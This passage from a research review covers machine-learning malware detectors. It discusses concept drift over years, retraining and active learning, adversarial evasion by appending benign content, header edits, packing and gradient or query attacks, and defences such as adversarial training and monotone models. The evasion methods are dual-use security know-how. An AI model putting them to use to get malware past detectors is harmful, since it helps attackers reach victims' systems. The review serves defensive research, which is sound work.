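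ROC AUC and precision-recall AUC can rank models differently. On the Android part of the challenge set, trees trained only on Android apps had a higher ROC AUC than trees trained on all formats (0.910 against 0.870) but a much lower precision-recall AUC (0.237 against 0.764). The test had only 256 malicious apps, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Drift over several years

Many detectors are used for much longer than twelve weeks. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained detectors with Drebin's features on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each of those years for a test within the same period. They then tested the detectors on later years without updating them. The table gives the average F1.

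| Detector | 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.975 | 0.595 | 0.472 |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.972 | 0.566 | 0.476 |
| Linear model | 0.950 | 0.529 | 0.419 |

The neural network's performance declined over time about as much as the trees' did. Almost all of the loss came from missed malware. The share of malware that the trees missed rose from 1.7% to 50.5% and then 64.1%, while their false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. An outdated detector may therefore show no obvious sign of failing, because it raises few false alarms and most of the malware it misses goes unnoticed.

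F1 declined unevenly. It dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered from 2018 to the 2019–2022 period, and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. For the trees, the standard deviation across years and repeated runs was about 0.28 in both later periods, so the averages in the table are a poor guide to most individual years.

Some of these swings may come from the dataset. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps but could not find enough malware for 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which include the years of the sharp drops. A smaller share of malware lowers F1 even when the detector performs equally well. For example, with a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 2%, F1 is 0.66 if half the apps are malicious and 0.53 if 5% are. The rise in missed malware does not depend on this share, so the long-term loss is real, but the year-to-year pattern is less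 certain.

Other Android studies also found large losses in accuracy over time. *Moirae* (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2011 to 2016. DroidEvolver, one of these detectors, had an F1 of 0.917 on apps from 2017 but 0.602 on those from 2021. Alharbi and Syed cite a test in which F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of training. Moirae's own detector, a group of AI agents that run each app and have not been trained on labelled malware, kept an accuracy of roughly 87–92% in every year. Its test of ageing was less demanding, because the AI models in a 2026 system have presumably learned from text written after 2021. Its detection rate also fell to about 77% on apps from 2021, which the paper attributes to the agents not triggering some of the malicious behaviour.

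Recent Windows results are closer to a steady decline. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided test files from June 2023 to December 2024 into four equal groups by date. A detector based on EMBER's features had an F1 of 0.948 on the oldest group, then 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905. AsmRAG's own method compares a program's machine code with that of known programs, and its F1 fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. Eighteen months is too short to show whether Windows detectors would later recover and fall again as the Android ones did, and grouping files over several months smooths out shorter changes in accuracy.

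Windows studies also tend to have weaker data on harmless software. *LFreeDA* (2025) takes its harmless files from clean installations of Windows and common applications. These files have no dates, so the paper assumes harmless software stays fairly stable. The steady false positive rates in LAMDA suggest that harmless software drifts less than malware, but this can't be tested with undated files.

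### Lucky years and easy datasets

A test that follows TESSERACT's rules can still mislead. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, that both follow the rules and overlap from 2014 to 2018. The researchers trained detectors on each year's data and tested them on the next year's. The table gives the F1-based AUT for Drebin's linear model and the DeepDrebin network.

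| Dataset and detector | Tested on 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph, Drebin | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| APIGraph, DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Transcendent, Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Transcendent, DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

On Transcendent, DeepDrebin scores 0.55 when tested only on 2017 and 0.82 when tested only on 2018. The ranking also changes with the year, with Drebin ahead in three years and DeepDrebin in the fourth. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several training years. On Transcendent, these are 0.72 ± 0.06 for Drebin and 0.70 ± 0.10 for DeepDrebin.

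Different labelling thresholds also contribute to the gap between the datasets. APIGraph counts an app as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus engines flag it, while Transcendent requires four. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two engines, one detector's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77 for the whole test period, and to 0.68 for the last 18 months. A strict threshold hides part of the drift because it excludes malware on which engines disagree.

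APIGraph also takes its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from the VirusShare collection, so a model can learn where an app came from instead of whether it is malicious. In a separate experiment, Chow and colleagues took harmless apps from one group of app stores and malware from another, and DeepDrebin reached an F1 of 0.90. When they swapped the sources in the test set, its F1 fell to 0.07.

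Months with few samples can also distort the results. Transcendent has only 75 apps for December 2016, but AUT gives that month the same weight as any other. Ponte and colleagues similarly criticise earlier work on Windows for ignoring how many files each period contained. The dates may also be wrong. Many datasets use the modification date stored in an app's code, which attackers can change, and old malware often reappears years later.

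This work produced the Hypercube dataset, which takes all its apps from Google Play and dates them by when developers uploaded them. *DRMD* (2025) describes a version with 159,839 apps from 2021 to 2023. Herzog and colleagues use a version extended to 2024. They train on apps from 2021, use the first half of 2022 to tune and update their detectors, and report results only for the following 30 months. This is a much stricter test than a random split, but it covers a single app store, and Chow and colleagues found that detectors trained on Google Play apps did badly on apps from other stores.

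### Keeping a detector up to date

Retraining the detector on new files can counter drift, but someone first has to determine which files are malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. They compared several ways of updating a detector over the 24 test months.

| Method | Apps to label | Apps left undecided | AUT, Drebin | AUT, MaMaDroid |
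|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Active learning, 5% of apps | 3,589 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Active learning, 25% of apps | 17,989 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Monthly retraining on all apps | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Refusing to judge uncertain apps | 0 | 10,283 (Drebin), 3,595 (MaMaDroid) | 0.72 | 0.28 |

At 80 files a day, labelling every app would take 900 days, longer than the test itself. Active learning reduces this work by choosing the files whose labels should help most. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues picked the apps whose classifications were least certain. Labelling 1% of the apps took about nine days in total and achieved more than half of the possible improvement for Drebin. Labelling more than 25% brought almost no further improvement. The weakness of this method is that it does not select malware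 with a confidently low score, which may include some of the most evasive files.

Labels from VirusTotal cost less than manual analysis but take time to become reliable. Expert reports give more trustworthy labels but are often even slower. In the AndroTruth dataset, Bai and colleagues found that 11% of the malware appeared in a public report within 30 days of its first submission to VirusTotal, while 28% took more than a year. An extended version of the original study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that detectors could still perform inconsistently over time even when retrained.

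Changing the training data can help without new labels. Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training set from 10% to 50% by leaving out harmless apps. Its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but its false alarms over the two years rose from 274 to 4,160, more than most users would accept. Another option is to combine several kinds of evidence, which kept Trident's F1 stable for a year without new labels.

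Some researchers retrain only when the data have changed. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues used a model trained on the features of earlier files to identify outliers among new files, and retrained the classifier when the ratio of outliers to typical files changed. Across 400 experiments with different models, malware families and update methods, retraining this way was only slightly less accurate than retraining at fixed intervals and required fewer new models. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) cites an earlier study of this approach that trained about 40% fewer models and stayed within 0.5% of the accuracy of regular retraining.

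The main advantage of these signals is that they do not need labels, whereas a drop in accuracy becomes visible only after the true labels arrive. Retraining still needs labels, so the signals mostly save computing. They are also imperfect. Kalný and colleagues trained decision trees on successive periods of EMBER2024 and measured how much the trees' rules changed. Larger rule changes went with larger losses of accuracy for every pair of malware families in only one of their configurations, which used two-month periods.

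Continual learning also saves computing, by updating the existing model with new files instead of retraining it on everything. The update can overwrite what the model had learned about older malware, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This matters because old malware still circulates, as companies confirmed to Chow and colleagues. With replay, the developer adds a small selection of old files to each update. According to Haque and colleagues, earlier research found that replay reduces forgetting more than other methods do. Alharbi and Syed describe one version, MADAR, that replays both typical and unusual files so that rare kinds of malware stay in the training data. Replay requires the developer to keep old files or their features, and the new files still need labels.

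A detector can also withhold its verdict on unfamiliar files, which is the purpose of Transcend, a method from 2017. It first measures how unusual a new file is compared with known files of each class, using a "non-conformity" score $\alpha$. For class $c$, with $n_c$ known files, it then calculates

$$p_c = \frac{\text{number of known files in class } c \text{ with } \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}}{n_c}$$

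If only 5 of 1,000 known harmless apps are at least as unusual as a new app, its p-value for the harmless class is 0.005. When the p-value for the class the detector chose is too low, Transcend sets the file aside. A file that resembles neither class can have low p-values for both. An ordinary score between 0 and 1 cannot show this, because a low probability of malware implies a high probability that the file is harmless.

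Pendlebury and colleagues used a rule of this kind for the last row of the table. It raised Drebin's AUT to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps undecided, about one in seven, and checking them by hand would take 129 days. For MaMaDroid, it left fewer apps undecided and slightly lowered the AUT. The scores presumably cover only the apps that received a verdict, so Drebin's higher AUT does not mean it caught more malware. The number of undecided apps also grew in the second year, so the rule only delays the need for retraining.

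### Drift and evasion together

An outdated detector might also be easier to evade. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, a 2026 study, tested this on KronoDroid, an Android dataset that covers 2008 to 2020. The study used static features (permissions and the types of request an app responds to) and dynamic ones (counts of system calls), from apps run on emulators and on real phones. It trained seven kinds of detector on each year's data and tested them on data from later years. To simulate evasion, it used a simple substitute model to calculate small changes to the test apps' feature values, then applied those changes.

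The main measure is the drop in accuracy on altered apps compared with a test from the training year. This drop grew with the time between training and testing, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.76. The table compares detectors trained on a single year with detectors trained on all data up to that year.

| Features | Training data | Accuracy, unaltered apps | Accuracy, altered apps | Loss against same-year test |
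|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | One year | 0.807 | 0.498 | 0.105 |
| Static, emulator | All years so far | 0.827 | 0.563 | 0.036 |
| Static, phone | One year | 0.861 | 0.596 | 0.096 |
| Static, phone | All years so far | 0.874 | 0.615 | 0.014 |
| Dynamic, emulator | One year | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.180 |
| Dynamic, emulator | All years so far | 0.605 | 0.572 | 0.227 |
| Dynamic, phone | One year | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.169 |
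| Dynamic, phone | All years so far | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.187 |

Training on more years considerably reduced the loss for detectors using static features, but it made those using dynamic features worse, even on unaltered apps. Outdated recordings do not seem to fully explain the worse results, because training on only the latest three years also gave lower accuracy than training on a single year.

The correlations are weaker evidence of a link between drift and evasion than they appear, because accuracy on altered apps also falls when a detector makes more ordinary mistakes. With dynamic features, the alterations changed a single-year detector's correct verdict in only 0.2–0.3% of cases, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy must come from ordinary drift. With static features, the alterations worked far more often, in about 20% of cases. But for single-year detectors, the median ratio of the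 success rate in later years to that in the training year was 1.02 on the emulator data and 1.00 on the phone data. An older detector was therefore typically no easier to evade, although it made more mistakes overall.

However, some detectors trained on early years lost accuracy faster on altered apps than on unaltered ones, which suggests that drift can make evasion easier. Training on all available years also did not reliably weaken the attack. With static features, the attack's success rate rose from 22.2% to 25.6% on the emulator data and from 18.2% to 23.6% on the phone data, although the paper describes retraining as reducing it. The study altered only lists of feature values and did not build modified apps to check that they would still install and run.

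## Altering a malicious file to evade a detector

A detector can also miss malware because someone has altered the file to evade it. Researchers have evaded most kinds of static detector this way, sometimes by changing only a few bytes. It is much less clear how often criminals do this, since they have simpler ways to avoid detection.

### How programs differ from images

The idea of altering a file to evade a detector comes from image recognition, where small pixel changes calculated to mislead a classifier can make it label a panda as a gibbon, although a person sees no difference. As Aryal, Gupta and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, the main constraint on such image attacks is that people must not notice the change. An altered malicious program must instead still load and do its work, and one wrong byte can stop it from starting.

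In another way, malware gives the attacker more freedom. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that nobody judges a program by how its bytes look. If it still does harm after 1,000 of its bytes are changed, it is still malware. An attacker can therefore make very large changes, but only where they do not break the program.

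Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the difference formally. A detector converts a program $z$ into a list of features $\mathbf{x} = \varphi(z)$ and computes how well the list fits each class. An attack on the features alone looks for the change $\boldsymbol\delta$ that makes the list fit the harmless class best compared with the malicious one:

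$$\boldsymbol\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol\delta}\; \big[\,h_{\text{malicious}}(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta) - h_{\text{harmless}}(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta)\,\big] \quad\text{subject to } \boldsymbol\delta \models \Omega$$

The functions $h$ measure the fit, and $\Omega$ stands for limits on the features, such as a rule that the attacker can add function calls but not remove them. The attack succeeds if the difference falls below zero.

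This produces a list of numbers, but the attacker needs a program. Usually no procedure can turn the list back into one, because $\varphi$ discards most of the file. Many programs share the same byte counts, for instance, and some combinations of features may not match any working program. Real changes to a program also have side effects, so adding one function alters its size, its byte counts and the entropy of a section. The attacker therefore has to change the program itself and check how the features change.

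Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that any such attack must meet. The first is the set of available transformations, which are the changes the attacker can make automatically. The second is preserved semantics, which means the program must still do what it did before. No general method can prove that two programs are equivalent, so researchers run both and compare the results. The third is plausibility, which means the altered program should look genuine to an analyst who inspects it. The fourth is robustness to preprocessing, since a detector may clean up a file before the model scores it. One earlier attack added entries to an Android app's list of declared permissions, but a detector could remove them with a simple check for permissions that the app never uses.

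Pierazzi and colleagues showed that an attack could meet all four by automatically transplanting code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. On a dataset of about 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both Drebin's linear model and a version hardened against evasion, taking a few minutes per app on average. Studies that change only feature values, like the one on drift and evasion described above, skip the hardest part of the attack and may overstate its success.

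### Types of change and why they work

Some changes exploit parts of the file that the detector uses but Windows does not. MalConv learned from its training files which bytes to use, and it came to rely partly on the old DOS header. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) reported that changing only unused bytes in this header let 52 of 60 malicious programs evade MalConv. The header presumably differed between the malicious and harmless training files for reasons unrelated to malice. *Adversarial EXEmples* found the same limited change generally ineffective against the other detectors it tested, so the weakness came from what MalConv had learned.

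Other changes add content that the loader ignores. Why this works against MalConv follows from its pooling step. If $m_j$ is the highest output of filter pair $j$ in the original file, and the added content $A$ leaves the rest in place, the new value is

$$m_j' = \max\Big(m_j,\ \max_{t\in A}\, g_{t,j}\Big) \ge m_j$$

The added content cannot lower any of these values, so all the evidence of malice remains. But the layers after the pooling treat some patterns as signs of a harmless program, and the attacker can add enough of these to outweigh that evidence. The patterns can go anywhere in the file, because pooling discards position. Drebin's linear model has a similar weakness, since it adds up the weights of an app's strings. If an app scores 2 points above the threshold and each added string lowers the score by 0.25, nine strings bring it below.

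The first published attacks on MalConv, in 2018, used added content of this kind. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) reports that the attack in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* evaded the network in 60% of cases while changing less than 1% of a file's bytes, and that another, by Kreuk and colleagues, evaded it in 99% of cases. Kreuk and colleagues argued that their changes left the programs' behaviour intact but offered no further justification.

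A fixed input window also weakens a detector, because the attacker can ignore everything outside the window and may be able to change what falls inside it. *Adversarial EXEmples* compared MalConv with a deeper network that reads the first 100 kilobytes and preserves some information about position. All the attacks worked well against MalConv, but only those that moved existing content worked well against the deeper network. Training the deeper network on over ten times as many files barely changed its robustness, so the design seems to matter more than the amount of data. However, the evidence is limited because the attacks used only 104 malicious programs.

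Nasr and colleagues tested Magika, Google's neural network for identifying file types, which helped Gmail send each attachment to the right specialised scanner. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files, though the altered files did not have to remain valid. The version they tested reads 1,536 bytes of a file, however large the file is, so five bytes is about 0.3% of what the network reads. That is similar to the changes used against image classifiers.

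Adding material from harmless programs also works against detectors that use engineered features, since it adds ordinary text, imports and byte patterns. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues measured the effect in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), using lists of imported functions from 3,799 Windows programs. Adding 20 imports, chosen to make the malware resemble a particular category of harmless software, reduced the detection rate from 87.5% to 30%. Because they worked with lists of imports, the result shows how easily the detector can be misled but not how many working programs would evade it.

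Adding material to a file makes it larger. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026), one such method increased file size by more than 1,000% on average in one of two collections. He and colleagues observe that most attacks based on repeated queries only add harmless features and leave the malicious ones in place. A detector that did not count harmless content as evidence that a file is safe would resist these attacks much better, and some of the defences in the next section use this idea.

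An attacker can rewrite a program's instructions without changing its results, which affects detectors that examine code structure. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that adds functions which run but have no lasting effect. These change the graph of calls between functions, which some graph networks use to recognise malware. Two earlier attacks evaded one of these networks at most 2% of the time, while PhantomCall's best version evaded it in most cases. A detector's resistance to older attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will resist one designed for the features it uses. Editing compiled code is riskier than adding unused bytes, because a small error can crash the program.

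Packing hides most of the original file at once, including its code, text and imports. Košťál and Jureček summarise an early experiment by Anderson and others in 2018, in which packing was the most consistently effective of about ten types of change. But some detectors treat packed content as a sign of malware, so packing may instead raise a file's maliciousness score.

### Searching for a change that works

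Even the parts of a file that are safe to change can be changed in a huge number of ways. A white-box attacker can use the gradient, which shows how the detector's score would respond to a small change in each input. With the network fixed, the attacker uses the gradient to adjust the file, much as training uses gradients to adjust the network's parameters. This is harder with bytes than with pixels, because following the gradient may lead to a point in the embedding space that corresponds to no byte, and the attacker then has to use a real byte nearby. The method also doesn't work directly on decision trees, whose scores change in jumps.

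A black-box attacker can instead submit altered files repeatedly and keep the changes that lower the detector's score. This works much better if the detector returns its score. If it returns only "malicious" or "harmless", the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped until the file gets through.

An attacker who prepares the file on a substitute model avoids most of these queries. Nasr and colleagues tested how well such attacks transfer between copies of Magika that differed only in the randomness of their training. When ten bytes were changed, files prepared on one copy succeeded against another 35% of the time, compared with 90% when they were prepared on the target itself. Preparing the files on several copies at once brought the success rate much closer to that of a direct attack. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gives only limited protection against an attacker who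 can obtain similar training data.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which sequences of changes tend to succeed, and can then apply what it learned to new files. It has often done little better than random choice. In the 2018 experiment, the trained program evaded its target for 10–24% of files, depending on the dataset, only about two percentage points more than random changes did. On one dataset, the program's changes reduced the median number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a file from 54 to 26, but random changes reduced it to 16. What the program had learned was evidently specific to its target and helped little against other products.

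The reinforcement-learning method in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* was designed to alter malicious files while keeping them working. Košťál and Jureček report that it evaded EMBER's decision trees in 53.8% of cases and MalConv in 11.4%. It evaded commercial products on VirusTotal in 2.3% of cases on average, compared with 11.7% for random changes.

### Commercial products and competitions

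In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that it had bypassed Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product. Its researchers found that the product strongly favoured one popular game. When they added text from the game to malware, the product accepted most of the samples they tried. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and released a fix. Like many academic attacks, this one added harmless content to malware, but the researchers found it by studying the product instead of running an automated search.

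Public evasion competitions ran from 2019 to 2022. At first, contestants had to alter Windows malware so that several static detectors failed to flag it. The organisers ran the altered files in a sandbox to check that they still behaved as before. Later rounds added phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords.

In the 2021 phishing task, contestants had to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Research papers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's working time.

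### Recent measurements

Three recent studies report high success rates, but against different targets and with very different checks on the altered files.

| Study | Target | Attacker's knowledge | Success rate | Check that altered files still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Magika, seven file formats | White-box | 90% with 13 changed bytes | Changes chosen to preserve format and function |
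| Košťál and Jureček | EMBER's trees (2018 model) | Black-box | 98.4% and 92.2% in two collections | None |
| *PhantomCall* | MalConv and two graph networks | Black-box, with scores | 85–100% | Sandbox; 86–97% of evaluated files kept their behaviour |

An altered file is useful to an attacker only if it evades the detector and still works. If PhantomCall's lowest two rates occurred together, about 73% of the original files would yield a useful altered file. This is still high for a black-box attack, and the malware dated from 2025. But the attack needs the detector's numerical score, which a commercial product may not reveal.

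The 98.4% evasion rate from Košťál and Jureček is probably the least informative result, though it sounds like the strongest. They used several automatic methods to alter malware from a public collection, chose the best version of each file, and released 77,943 altered files. In the part sorted by malware family, EMBER had detected only 18,750 of the 44,607 original files (42.1%). The 98.4% is the share of those detected files that got past EMBER after alteration (18,441). In the part sorted by type of malware, 23,239 of the 25,204 originally detected files did so. The combined rate is 94.8%, and EMBER detected the original but missed the altered version for only about 53% of the released files.

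Some alterations helped the detector. In the family part, EMBER flagged 3,001 altered files whose originals it had missed. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still ran, and they acknowledge that such tools sometimes produce faulty programs. One of their methods sometimes returned the original file unchanged, or the same output for many different inputs, and they removed these cases from the released set.

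The age of the target detector matters most. The newer EMBER2024 model detected 97.6% of the original family files, and Košťál and Jureček's methods had a relatively low success rate against it. They conclude that none of their methods could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. Most of the ten leading antivirus products they examined on VirusTotal also resisted evasion well, although some other products were highly vulnerable.

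Košťál and Jureček cite a 2024 system whose developers reported evading two top-rated commercial detectors in 92.6% and 98.5% of cases. Košťál and Jureček got weaker results with the same system, but they had to replace the commercial packer it relied on with a free one. Their results therefore do not refute the original claim, though packing may have accounted for much of the system's success.

Nasr and colleagues came closest to testing a system in use, although Magika only decides which scanner examines a file. With Google's permission, they sent one malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and other checks on the file's type also had to fail. The test proves that the weakness was real but does not measure how often the attack would succeed against the whole system. Google has since deployed a more robust version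 of Magika.

### Whether real attackers use these methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom need these techniques. In their presentation of the paper, they report finding no case involving adversarial examples or gradients in a public database of AI incidents. They also obtained data on some 9,000 pages that a security company's phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks known for decades.

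This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because a page altered well enough to get a confident "harmless" verdict would not have been among the uncertain ones. The data also concern phishing rather than malware, and an attacker can easily make a new phishing page. Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients, but say they "cannot prove it (yet)".

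*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also supports their view. It reviewed published cases of supposedly real attacks on machine learning and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, sometimes against real products. Such cases show that an attack is possible, but not that a criminal would choose it.

The strongest reason to expect attackers to use simple methods is that they take less effort. Malware authors already upload their programs to VirusTotal and revise them until no engine flags them. This manual black-box search requires no knowledge of machine learning and covers dozens of products at once. Gmail was an exception because Google had published the exact network it was using. Nasr and colleagues argue that this made the gradient attack easier than disguising the malware from a specialised scanner. Attackers may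 therefore turn to gradient attacks when a company uses a public model, even if they rarely do so now.

Malware altered in the laboratory also does not closely resemble new malware. *Phantomware* (2026) applied existing white-box and black-box attacks to samples from 57 malware families to test whether the altered samples could stand in for emerging malware when training a detector. It found that the samples were not diverse or representative enough. A study by He and colleagues found that methods for detecting concept drift identify a large share of adversarial malware, probably because the alterations make the files unusual. An altered file can therefore evade the classifier and still be flagged by a drift detector.

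For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' protected computers, and the company's products blocked all of them. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files used to test defences, or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product.

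These figures provide little evidence about adversarial malware, because Unit 42 selected samples that AI had helped to write or that used AI in their operation or branding, not files altered to fool a classifier. The data from customers' computers end in June 2025, more than a year before publication. Unit 42 searched for exact copies of the 405 files, so a version with even one changed byte would not have counted. The study suggests that using AI to write malware had not, by then, made it much harder to detect.

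One of the 12 samples was a trojan that posed as a recipe app and reached more than 50 organisations. It had a valid digital signature, since revoked, which at first kept static analysis from flagging it, and its contents were packed or encrypted. The company's products detected it through its behaviour, its unusual signer and its very high entropy. The attackers had exploited a static detector's tendency to treat signed files as safe, apparently without searching for adversarial changes.

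Some attackers now target AI systems directly, for example by writing comments meant to mislead language models. But no well-documented criminal campaign has yet used gradients or automated queries to evade malware classifiers, though one would be hard to recognise from the altered files alone.

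## Training detectors to withstand altered files

Attackers can easily add harmless content to malware, so a detector misled by such content is at risk even if they don't automate the search for changes. Developers can train the detector on altered malware, or design it so that added content never lowers a file's malware score. They can also have it classify many partial copies of a file and combine the results by vote, which guarantees that small changes to the file won't alter the verdict. All of these defences reduce accuracy, increase computing time or both.

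### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data. In symbols, it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\lambda \max_{x'\in P(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on a file, $y$ is the file's correct label, and $P(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that still work. The inner maximum represents an attacker who picks the version the current model gets most wrong, and the outer minimum represents the developer adjusting the model to reduce that error. The weight $\lambda$, often 0.5, balances altered files against unaltered ones.

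Developers cannot search every altered version of a program for the one most likely to fool a detector, so they approximate this worst case by running a known attack. The detector then learns to resist that attack, but its resistance to others is uncertain. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied this min-max approach to detectors that use yes-or-no features. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared the approach with other defences and found that only this approach gave significant robustness, mostly against the attacks used in training.

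Adversarial training took longer for detectors that read raw bytes, because every altered training file must still be a working program. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) applied it to MalConv using three white-box attacks. One attack replaces instructions with equivalent ones, another moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect, and the third adds bytes at the end of the file. The slowest originally took 4,424 seconds per file, so one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues used weaker versions of the attacks, sped up the code and ran over 140 processes on 13 servers, which cut a pass to between one and ten days.

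The table shows how often each attack succeeded against 100 malicious programs that the model had not seen in training.

| Attack | Before training | Best result, trained on the same attack | Trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved code | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Equivalent instructions | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Added bytes | 84% | 30% | 21% |

Training on altered files lowered the detection rate on unaltered malware. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, detection fell from 96.1% to about 95% after training on either of the code attacks, to 90.1% after training on added bytes, and to 91.2% after training on all three. Training on larger amounts of added bytes reduced it to 17%.

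Training on files altered to mislead a detector protects it better than training on files altered at random. Training on randomly moved code reduced one attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, while training on versions chosen to mislead the model reduced it to 13%. Training on files enlarged by 1% gave nearly as much protection against 5% enlargement as training on files enlarged by 5%.

Training against one attack only partly protected the model against others. Training on moved code reduced the success rate of equivalent-instruction attacks from 26% to 15% and of added-byte attacks from 84% to 65%, but training on equivalent instructions barely helped against the other two. Lucas and colleagues also tested the model trained on all three attacks against other changes, such as adding and renaming sections. It detected an average of 49% of the altered files, compared with 23% for the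 original model.

In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed for training by 91% on average. They estimate that the earlier approach takes 12 to 463 days of processor time per model. Because training files never need to run, their method, GreedyBlock-training, can change bytes in ways that mislead the model even if this breaks the program. It also discourages the model from relying too heavily on a few bytes. The strongest attack's success rate fell from as much as 100% to under 20%, and the detection rate was above 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

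### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

A detector that has learned to resist one set of altered files may still miss the files an attacker makes next. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, describe this as a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*(\theta)),y\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S(x)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

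Here, $D$ is the training set, $S(x)$ is the set of changes that keep the program working, and $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the attacker's best change against the current model. The attacker's goal $L_{\text{atk}}$ can differ from the developer's error $L$. If the two are the same, this becomes the min-max problem above, with all the weight on altered files.

In practice, training proceeds in rounds. An attack program looks for altered files that evade the current detector, the developer retrains the detector on these and all earlier ones, and the program then attacks the new detector. The experiment used a separate random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, for each of three malware families. The table shows the share of malicious test files that evaded detection.

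| Family | No defence | One round of retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

For DCRat, the attack produced 155 evasive files in each of three rounds and then stopped working. A developer who gave up after two rounds would have seen little sign of progress.

These results are promising but come from a very small test. Each family had 500 files, half of them harmless, and judging by the percentages, only about 50 malicious files per family were used for testing. With no evasions among 50 files, the true evasion rate could still be about 6%. For Strab, the average number of queries needed to evade the detector rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure seems to come from a single file. The same attack program produced both the training and the test files, so the experiment does not show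 whether the detectors would resist a different program.

The comparison with one round of retraining also makes the gain look larger than it is. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues were already creating altered files to evade the latest version of their model throughout training. A comparison with that method would be more informative.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A monotone detector removes the attacker's main advantage by design, because adding content to a file can never lower its score. Suppose a file has the set of features $S$, the detector flags it because its score $f(S)$ is at least the threshold $\tau$, and the attacker adds any set of features $A$. Then

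$$f(S\cup A)\;\ge\; f(S)\;\ge\;\tau$$

and the detector still flags the file. The first inequality is the definition of a monotone detector and the second is the original detection. The argument places no limit on the size of $A$ and makes no assumption about what the attacker knows, so it covers white-box attackers too.

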